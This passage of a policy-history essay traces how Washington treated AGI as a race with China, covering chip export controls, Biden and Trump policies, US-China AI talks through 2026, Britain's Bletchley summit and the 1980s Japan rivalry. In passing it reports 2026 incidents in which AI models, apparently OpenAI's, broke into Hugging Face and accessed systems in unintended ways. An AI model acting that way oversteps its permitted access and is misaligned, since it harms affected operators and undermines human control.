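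The coalition is still interested in AGI. Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon to study how China might reach it, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. But the coalition has mostly studied and discussed AGI, and its policies have been about AI in general. The 2024 recommendation owed a great deal to Kuiken, and the commission might never have made it without him. He had to persuade only eleven colleagues, who had nothing to lose by agreeing.

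## From Biden to Trump: what stayed and what changed

A president can do far more about AGI than the commission's twelve members can. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden on January 20, 2025, two months after the commission published its proposal. If the rivalry framing depended on who was president, it should have weakened or changed after that.

The handover is a flawed test because both presidents belonged to the China-competition coalition. Trump's first administration set out the coalition's program in its 2017 strategy, and Biden's team extended most of it. The handover can therefore show how much freedom a president has while treating AGI as a contest with China, but not what a president who rejected that framing would have done.

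| | Biden | Trump's second term |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Keep a large lead over China and make AI safe | Global dominance in AI |
| Near-term AGI | Some senior officials expected it | Leading advisers doubted it, and Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover |
| Chips | Deny China the best ones and license sales to most of the world | Sell China some powerful chips and spread American technology elsewhere, with tighter rules from November 2026 |
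| Safety rules | Developers of the largest models had to report to the government | Voluntary testing and audits |

### Biden's two aims

Biden's main AI safety measure was an executive order he signed on October 30, 2023. Its strictest rule applied to any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any developer was known to have used at the time. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft, and the results of its safety tests, but it did not need permission to train or release anything. The legal basis for this rule was a defense law, the Defense Production Act, which is also the law behind DX ratings. The order was partly about foreign rivals too, and told Commerce to propose a rule making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

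In his farewell address, Biden said that AI had to be safe and that America, not China, had to lead its development. In private, some of his officials reportedly said that everything in AI came back to China. That remark is secondhand and hard to check, but it fits Jake Sullivan's 2022 goal of keeping as large a lead as possible. Sullivan also took the danger seriously, telling Axios in his last days in office that the next few years would decide both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed.

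The Biden administration held only one formal round of talks on AI with China, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design those restrictions, co-led the American delegation.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little change from either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. It also included no way to verify compliance. But it was the first time the two leaders had agreed on a limit to the use of AI.

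In January 2025, a week before the handover, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to nearly the whole world. The rule aimed to keep Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips from smuggling them through a third country or renting them there. Companies could ship the chips fairly freely to 18 close allies and partners. Most other countries were each limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027, but could raise that cap by accepting American security terms. China and other countries under arms embargoes stayed shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models.

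### Dominance and DeepSeek

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. That ended AI developers' duty to report to the government, although the government's testing institute continued under a new name. Three days later he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and asked for an action plan.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration. A week later investors panicked, wiping almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes a dilemma for supporters of the chip controls. Either the controls had kept the best American chips from DeepSeek, which had shown it could innovate without them, or DeepSeek had obtained banned chips and the controls had failed. The House select committee concluded that the company had bought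 restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

A third possibility, if DeepSeek's account is accurate, is that R1 mainly showed the effect of a gap in the 2022 controls. The company reported training the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The evidence was ambiguous enough that people could cite DeepSeek in support of almost any chip policy they already favored.

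Trump's officials were more open than Biden's about citing China as a reason not to slow AI development. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times that he did not know whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan predicts that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it calls for freeing companies from "bureaucratic red tape", as Roll Call quotes it. It also includes measures familiar from the Biden administration, such as testing powerful models for national security risks, funding research on how to control AI, and closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. The largest change was in export promotion, as the administration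 offered American chips, models and data services to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Phenomenal World compares this to a simplified version of the diffusion rule, since both plans used American technology to mark out a zone of influence. However, Biden rationed the technology, while Trump wanted to sell as much of it as possible.

### Winning by market share

Two of Trump's AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, defined winning differently. Krishnan wrote in August 2025 that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and that events had proved it wrong. If AGI is not about to decide the contest, the winner is the country whose technology the rest of the world uses. Krishnan proposed measuring this by market share, such as the proportion of the world's AI output produced by American models on American chips.

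The argument for selling chips to China is that engineers who have learned Nvidia's software are reluctant to switch, so selling to them now makes later sales easier. The income also pays for better American chips, while Huawei loses orders that would have helped it improve its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

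The main objection is that selling chips to China also adds to its computing power immediately. Beijing has been trying to replace foreign chips since 2014, so its companies might use American ones only until domestic chips are good enough. As with the 2022 controls, how much this matters depends on how soon AGI arrives.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's 2023 rule. It has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but moves data in and out of memory faster, which makes it good at running finished models for users. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied the president. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales in China.

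Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick that the reversal was "a strategic misstep". According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, given China's history with the opium trade, and they responded by telling developers not to buy H20s.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200's rated processing power is nearly seven times the H20's. The next month the Commerce Department set conditions, including tests by an American laboratory and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

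Members of Congress from both parties tried to take the decision away from the president. Senator Jim Banks's bill to give American buyers first refusal on AI chips was included in the Senate's version of the 2026 defense act, but negotiators removed it. Representative Brian Mast's bill would let Congress block AI chip sales much as it can block weapons sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, then approved a separate bill in March to require location verification for chips. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed a bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Banks and Mast were still promoting their bills in June.

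None of these bills had stopped the sales by late November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as seeing "a paucity of orders" from Chinese companies, because China was trying to build its own chips. If China buys few H200s, the sales will not make it dependent on Nvidia or strengthen it much, which weakens the case both for and against them.

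The dispute split the China-competition coalition, but both sides still argued in terms of competition with China. Mast called it "nonsensical" to give China any advantage, while Sacks and his allies argued that selling chips would help the United States keep its own. Meeks accused the administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China". His accusation had some basis. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, the Commerce Department suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed one.

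Policy tightened again on November 16, 2026, when Commerce filed a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million on the performance scale Biden's officials used in 2022, or about 760 H100s. Data centers above it that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared diversion to China, now also need licenses for advanced chips.

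The same rule formally repealed most of Biden's diffusion rule, which Trump's officials had declined to enforce since May 2025 after protests from industry and allies. They had rejected licensing for most of the world, but now restored part of it for the countries that worried them most. A scandal at Nvidia may have influenced the timing. Earlier that month, the New York Times reported that American security services suspected that a businesswoman who had an affair with Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets or national security had been compromised, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

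Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend toward tighter controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The trend holds for the number of rules, but less so for what China may buy. China may buy the H200, which has more than three times the processing power of the A100 that Biden restricted in 2022.

A different president would probably not have allowed those sales. The 2024 election was close enough that Kamala Harris could have won without much earlier history being different, and she would most likely have kept the Biden administration's chip policy. But she would also have readily used the language of rivalry. In accepting her party's nomination, she promised that America would lead the world in AI and that America, not China, would win "the competition for the 21st century".

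### September 2026

The accidents of summer 2026 challenged the view of AGI as a contest with China more than the change of president had, because they happened in American laboratories. On September 14, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down, Trump published six posts calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. He compared it to climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also said the country must not lose the race with China.

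Many of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley already believed that somebody had manufactured the alarm. Basu (2026) recounts in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks had attributed it to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The year before, Vance had accepted that AI might get out of control but argued that China made a pause too risky. Trump now denied the danger itself, so he had less reason to discuss it with anyone.

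Yet ten days later Trump welcomed Xi to Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI in general. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would call for an alert or what one government would have to tell the other.

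American officials limited the agreement as soon as they announced it. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump was blunter, telling reporters on September 26, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*), and by early October he had turned down further appeals to cooperate with Beijing on safety.

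### The order and the accord

On September 29 Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. He also signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Huang, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to review the auditor's findings. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they would also try to ensure that their AI did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is roughly what had gone wrong that summer. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of naming about ten people to oversee it.

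The accord was an odd document for a president who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, but he had political reasons to sign it: the midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The accord also resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023, which included outside testing of new models. Biden later added a reporting requirement. According to the accord, turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but on the day he signed it, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

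Those promises don't depend on China, since a company would have the same reasons to audit its controls if China had no AI industry. So Trump's administration could respond to a danger from American AI without mentioning the rivalry, as long as the response was voluntary. China came up when someone proposed binding requirements for companies.

### Shenzhen

Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue differently from Trump. In a speech on November 10, he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Such an exchange would go well beyond the complaints the two sides had traded in Geneva.

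Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. Biden and Xi had made such an agreement only for nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers far more situations but is vaguer, since a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is arguably involved.

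The new chip rule took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

### Cooperation within a rivalry

Talks with China do not by themselves end the rivalry. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles for decades. The talks would weaken the framing of AGI as a contest only if Washington gave up something it wanted for the race, for example by dropping a chip restriction or slowing AI development at home. So far it has not. The administration has treated the talks as something the United States can safely hold because it is ahead, as Bessent had argued in May.

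The talks show that treating AGI as a contest with China leaves a president more room for diplomacy than the debate in Congress would suggest. In 2026 the rivalry was a stronger argument against regulating AI at home than against negotiating with China. Trump could agree with Xi to exchange warnings about dangerous AI while citing China as the reason not to restrict American companies.

The choice of officials may also matter. An architect of the chip controls helped lead the talks with China under Biden, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prepared them under Trump. The Treasury has an interest in steady economic relations with Beijing whichever party holds office, and under Janet Yellen it had doubted the chip controls in 2022. The theory of bureaucratic politics would predict Bessent's more cooperative language based on his job.

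If the dialogue continues, it will need American officials who regularly work on AI accidents as a problem both countries share, a job few people in Washington had before. But the dialogue rests on an understanding between Trump and Xi, with no statute or budget of its own, and Trump could end it as easily as he revoked Biden's order. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

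## The same technology in another capital: London in 2023

Britain had good reasons to treat advanced AI as a contest with China. It shares intelligence closely with the United States, it had banned new Huawei equipment from its 5G networks in 2020, and in March 2023 its review of foreign and defense policy called China an "epoch-defining" challenge. Yet that November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held a summit at Bletchley Park on the most serious dangers of AI and invited China. If another government wary of China could put the shared danger first, the technology and distrust of China cannot by themselves explain why Washington came to treat AGI as a contest.

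### Eight weeks in the spring of 2023

Sunak's government first focused on competitiveness. In April 2023 it committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* promised "sovereign" capabilities and a country that was "globally competitive in this strategic technology". Ministers also wanted Britain to set an example on safety, but they planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure and public services.

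On May 24 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks up to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), and agreed to work with the taskforce. OpenAI's Sam Altman had testified to the Senate eight days earlier, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei did so in July. Both governments heard from the same executives, so what the companies said in 2023 probably explains little of the difference between London and Washington.

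In June Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a post on an online forum, noted that he had written a Financial Times article that spring about the need to slow the race to "God-like" AI. Safety research was now a key focus of the taskforce, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary and had delegated authority to make decisions quickly, an arrangement copied from Britain's COVID vaccine taskforce. The companies promised early or priority access to their models. By September the government was calling the body the Frontier AI Taskforce.

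Matt Clifford, another investor, chaired a government agency that funds ambitious research. He advised on setting up the taskforce and then represented Sunak in preparations for the summit. In Washington, Eric Schmidt's commission had asked for a two-generation lead over China in chips. Both governments turned to people from the technology business, but the two groups had very different worries.

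### China at Bletchley Park

Foreign Secretary James Cleverly confirmed China's invitation in September, during a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. HuffPost UK quoted him as saying that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations". Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

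Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her argument that the removal of Huawei from Britain's networks "should have informed decisions" about whom to invite. Washington had extended its reasoning about Huawei to AI, but Sunak declined to do so. Oliver Dowden had announced the Huawei ban as digital secretary in 2020. He later confirmed, as deputy prime minister, that China had accepted the invitation, as LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported.

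A week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak quoted hundreds of experts who had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. His government also published an analysis of AI's risks that included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He drew several dangers from it, none of which depended on China: terrorists, criminals, chemical and biological weapons and, in the most extreme cases, a loss of human control.

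The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration at the summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models and refers to "unintended issues of control". But it does not mention extinction or AGI, it recommends that countries consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and it is not binding. The Biden administration could sign it without changing its chip controls.

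China's inclusion also had limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to work together on testing new models before release. *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) described these governments as "like-minded". Sunak was willing to discuss the danger with Beijing but not to involve it in testing Western models.

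### How the institutions differ

| | London | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a new body | A prime minister with a majority can create and fund one within months | A president can create an office, but Congress controls its budget |
| Bodies in the legislature devoted to China | Informal groups of members | The House select committee, and a commission that advises Congress |
| Early public money for AI safety | £100 million for the taskforce | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024 |
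| Military spending in 2023 | About a twelfth of America's | The highest in the world |
| Prospect of leading in AI alone | None | Good |

The sums are not quite comparable, because the British figure was not for a single year and at first covered much more than safety. Still, Hogarth could start hiring researchers before the American institute existed. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute in November, a little over six months after announcing the funding.

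A prime minister's freedom to act explains the speed of the British effort better than its direction. Sunak could have used the same powers to set up a body to compete with China, and the April announcement had pointed at least partly in that direction.

The lack of a committee on China probably mattered more for the direction Britain took. Parliament had plenty of critics of Beijing, and its Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, had published a harsh report that July on the government's handling of China. But Parliament had no official body whose main purpose was rivalry with China, with its own staff and regular hearings, so Truss had to make her case in a letter. Britain's smaller defense establishment also had fewer officials whose programs depended on that rivalry, and Sunak put the institute in the science department.

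Google DeepMind is based in London but has belonged to an American company since 2014, so a British prime minister who promised to beat China to AGI would have had to explain whose models Britain would use.

### A choice by a few people

The first reading of this history is that Sunak, Clifford, Hogarth and a few others chose differently from their American counterparts. The best evidence is that between April and June 2023, while Britain's place in the world stayed the same, Sunak met the company heads, decided to hold a summit and gave the taskforce to someone who wanted to slow the race. Few people were involved, and Labour, the main opposition party, complained that the government had kept it "in the dark" about the plans, according to PoliticsHome. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, also saw the summit as a risk Sunak himself was taking. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is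 a bold gamble*, Gill noted criticism of the summit's narrow guest list and focus on doom.

Liz Truss provides an unusually good counterfactual. She lost her job as prime minister in October 2022 because of her economic policy, not AI. If she had lasted another year, Britain would have had the same companies, intelligence and place in the world. She has said that Britain should not have invited China to the AI summit.

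However, politicians out of office can take positions they would abandon in office. Cleverly, who defended the invitation, had also been Truss's foreign secretary and might have persuaded her to support it. Experts' warnings about extinction also became much more prominent that May, which could have led another prime minister to give safety more priority.

### A choice made by position

The other reading is that a middle power gains from bringing larger ones together, so nearly any British leader would have tried something similar. A country that cannot win the AI race has little to lose by urging caution on those that might. Hosting the talks also gives it a say in the rules for technology that other countries build. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) described the summit as a way for Britain to assert itself in AI governance.

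Sunak's reasons fit this account. He said that Britain could not deal with AI's risks alone, that Britain ranked third in technology behind the United States and China, and that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment. These aims were sensible for a country in third place, but would have made less sense for the United States, which had a lead it could lose.

But a middle power can convene others on many subjects. When France hosted a later summit in Paris in February 2025, it called it the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and adoption, and little to catastrophic risk. France's position wasn't identical to Britain's, since it had its own AI company, Mistral, to promote. Even so, Britain's position as a middle power better explains why it wanted to host a summit than why the summit was about losing control of AI.

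### After Sunak

Sunak lost the general election of July 2024 to Labour under Keir Starmer. British policy should have changed after that if it had depended on a few people who then left, but stayed much the same if it had depended on Britain's position.

Britain's approach changed in January 2025, when Starmer's government adopted a plan for faster growth through AI. Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit on AI safety, wrote the plan. An adviser can believe in both safety and growth, but Clifford's second assignment suggests that advisers' influence depends partly on what the prime minister wants from them.

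On February 11, 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. A country that gains from convening others would normally sign. Defenders of the second reading can reply that Britain also gains from staying close to Washington, where Trump had just taken office. That is plausible, but if Britain's position can explain both hosting one summit and rejecting another's statement, it is hard to say what evidence would count against this reading. The refusal is also weak evidence that Starmer had abandoned the concerns of Bletchley, because the Paris statement contained so little about catastrophic harm.

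Three days later the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech but on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. The institute kept testing advanced models and studying how people might lose control of them. The change shows that a government can describe AI more in terms of security without framing it as a rivalry. The threats the British government named came mainly from criminals and other malicious users, and it did not announce a race with China.

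Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026, the month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told reporters in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI because of the institute's expertise and the country's ties with the European Union, the United States and China. A prime minister from another party was now making Sunak's case for Britain's role, which is the best evidence for the second reading. Other countries with no chance of leading in AI were doing something similar. That week, Norway and Finland launched an initiative on international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany and Canada, according to NTB's *Burnham*.

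Burnham also kept close to Washington. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that his first speech to the United Nations brought both an AI defense partnership with the United States and a push for global rules that Trump rejects. According to *UK's Burnham heads to US with pragmatism in mind for Trump meeting* (Piper, 2026), Starmer had gone out of his way to win Trump over, whereas Burnham had promised to press British interests even where Trump disagreed. Two leaders of the same party handled the same dependence on America differently, although the accidents of 2026 had also given Burnham more reason to speak up.

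On November 30, 2026, Burnham called for urgent international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warning that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails, none of which mentions a rival country.

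De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023. His return as a director of the institute suggests a way to combine the two readings: a few people created an office to study dangerous AI, and three years later it could present its findings to a prime minister who had played no part in creating it. But such an office can preserve a concern only while the people in charge are willing to listen. Biden's government created a similar institute in the same month, and Trump's 2026 national security memorandum gave it no task.

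### What one comparison can prove

London has talked about AI very differently from Washington, but so far it has not restricted its developers more. In autumn 2023, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", while two American senators proposed licensing AI developers. Three years later, Burnham's government still wanted international agreement before a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

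An American president who wanted to put the shared danger first would have faced a harder choice than Sunak did, because most of the leading companies were American. Asking them to slow down would have risked the American lead, and Britain had no such lead to lose. Sunak's example therefore does not show that Biden could have done the same without unacceptable political damage.

Distrust of China, the Huawei dispute and the arrival of powerful AI were all present in London, but the British government did not describe AGI as a race, so something else must have mattered in Washington. Britain had less power, a smaller military, no official China committee and different leaders. Any of these differences could have made the difference, and comparing only two countries cannot show which did.

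Most British prime ministers would probably have looked for some role in bringing other countries together on AI. But the decisions to make loss of control a main subject of the first summit, and to invite China to discuss it, depended much more on who held office in 2023.

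## The same capital with another rival: Japan in the 1980s

While the comparison with London shows how another capital responded to the same technology, the 1980s show how Washington responded when nearly everything else was different. Ronald Reagan was president, the rival was Japan, which was an American ally, and few of the people who later shaped policy on China were involved. If Washington reacted to Japan in much the same way, those people explain less of its reaction to China than they seem to.

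### The Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a plan for a "fifth generation" of computers, and in 1982 it began a ten-year project to build them. The project's engineers wanted to link many processors and program them in formal logic, so that the machines could draw conclusions from stored knowledge as well as calculate. The Japanese government spent roughly $400 million on it.

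In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take over AI, another American invention, and argued that the United States needed a project of its own. Other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little", according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, commissioned and then stopped funding. Congress, however, took him seriously. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond to Japan.

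DARPA had paid for Feigenbaum's research for years, and two companies he helped found, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won contracts under the agency's new program. He may have believed his warning, but it also served his interests, as Sam Altman's warning about China did in 2017.

### What DARPA's director believed

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted more funding for reasons that had little to do with Japan. He thought chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good researchers short of work. He took his case to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the fall of 1981, just as the Japanese were presenting their own plans.

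Cooper came to think the Japanese project was no major threat but would be very useful for getting money out of Congress. He, Kahn and others went to Japan and concluded that the country was far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong technical approach. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told Roland and Shiman. He said he had made the trip specifically to gather material for that argument.

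Kahn's drafts suggest that one rival could replace another in the argument for the spending. In September 1982 he cited competition with Japan, and in May 1983 he cited competition with the Soviet Union. DARPA also adjusted its pitch to each audience. It told researchers first about equipment and basic research, the armed services about robot vehicles and an electronic assistant for pilots, and Congress about Japan.

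Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and recommended spending much more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year. Cooper was exploiting an existing fear, much as technology companies later did with China.

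Reagan signed the first appropriation for DARPA's Strategic Computing program in December 1983. Over the next ten years DARPA spent about $1 billion on the program, on top of its existing computer research. The American response cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project. DARPA wanted to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person, which is close to what people now call AGI.

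DARPA did not achieve the program's overall goal. It canceled the robot vehicle and the pilot's assistant, but it helped make parallel computers practical and met its ambitious goals for speech recognition. In 1990 the Army used planning software from the program to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

Roland and Shiman attribute the program to Kahn's technical vision, Reagan's military buildup, the Japanese announcement and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They think it futile to guess what would have happened without any one of these factors. But Kahn already had his proposal, and Reagan was raising military spending quickly, so DARPA would probably have received more money for computing even if Japan had announced nothing, though Congress might well have approved a smaller increase.

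### Relief from antitrust law

Companies used the same fear to get a different kind of help. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), where engineers from competing companies would do research together. It opened in September 1983 with nineteen members, who invested $300 million over eight years.

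Many members did not want government money because they expected red tape. They also worried about antitrust law, under which a company that loses a lawsuit can owe three times the harm it caused. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 limited the liability of registered research ventures to the actual harm. By 1991 companies had registered more than 173 ventures. The companies had a reasonable case for this relief, since their Japanese competitors already did joint research with their government's help, but a venture could get it without having anything to do with Japan.

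### Protection for chip makers

Japan's challenge in chips was much more serious than its challenge in AI. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, found that the American share of the world market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's share rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent. But lost market share accounted for only a quarter of the 1985 drop in American chip companies' revenue, which sent their executives to Washington that year. A worldwide slump in demand accounted for the rest.

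The chip makers had also asked for help in 1982. The administration agreed to talks with Japan, but the State Department and the National Security Council would not let American negotiators even hint at retaliation. Three years later, under the same president, officials were far more welcoming. By then the country had a large trade deficit, and the administration feared that if it did nothing, Congress would pass a harsh trade bill.

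The companies disagreed about what to ask for. Those that sold chips wanted high prices, while IBM, which made chips for its own computers but also bought many, wanted low ones. IBM and other large buyers made the industry's trade association drop a demand for limits on Japanese imports. All the companies could support opening the Japanese market, so the association's 1985 petition focused on that.

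In the resulting 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost in America or elsewhere, and to help foreign producers win 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years. In March 1987 Reagan declared that Japan had broken the agreement and announced tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million worth of Japanese goods. The United States had not retaliated against Japan in this way since the Second World War.

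DRAM prices rose sharply in 1988. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concluded that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. It guaranteed unusually high profits to makers of memory chips, about 90 percent of which were Japanese by then, and raised costs for American computer makers. Yet the agreement was hard to abandon. Irwin points out that once it existed, even the agencies that had opposed it had a reason to enforce it, because the government's credibility was at risk.

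### The sale of Fairchild

In October 1986 Japan's Fujitsu offered about $200 million for Fairchild Semiconductor, a struggling firm whose former employees had founded many of Silicon Valley's companies. Fairchild's chief executive had invited the offer. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company that had bought it in 1979 without opposition from Washington.

This time officials argued for four months in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the panel that reviews foreign takeovers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987), the Treasury, the State Department and the president's economists wanted to allow the sale. The Pentagon was divided. Stephen Bryen, a deputy undersecretary, warned that America could lose the technology race "by default", while Richard Armitage, an assistant secretary, expected Fujitsu to bring technology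 that the American military could use.

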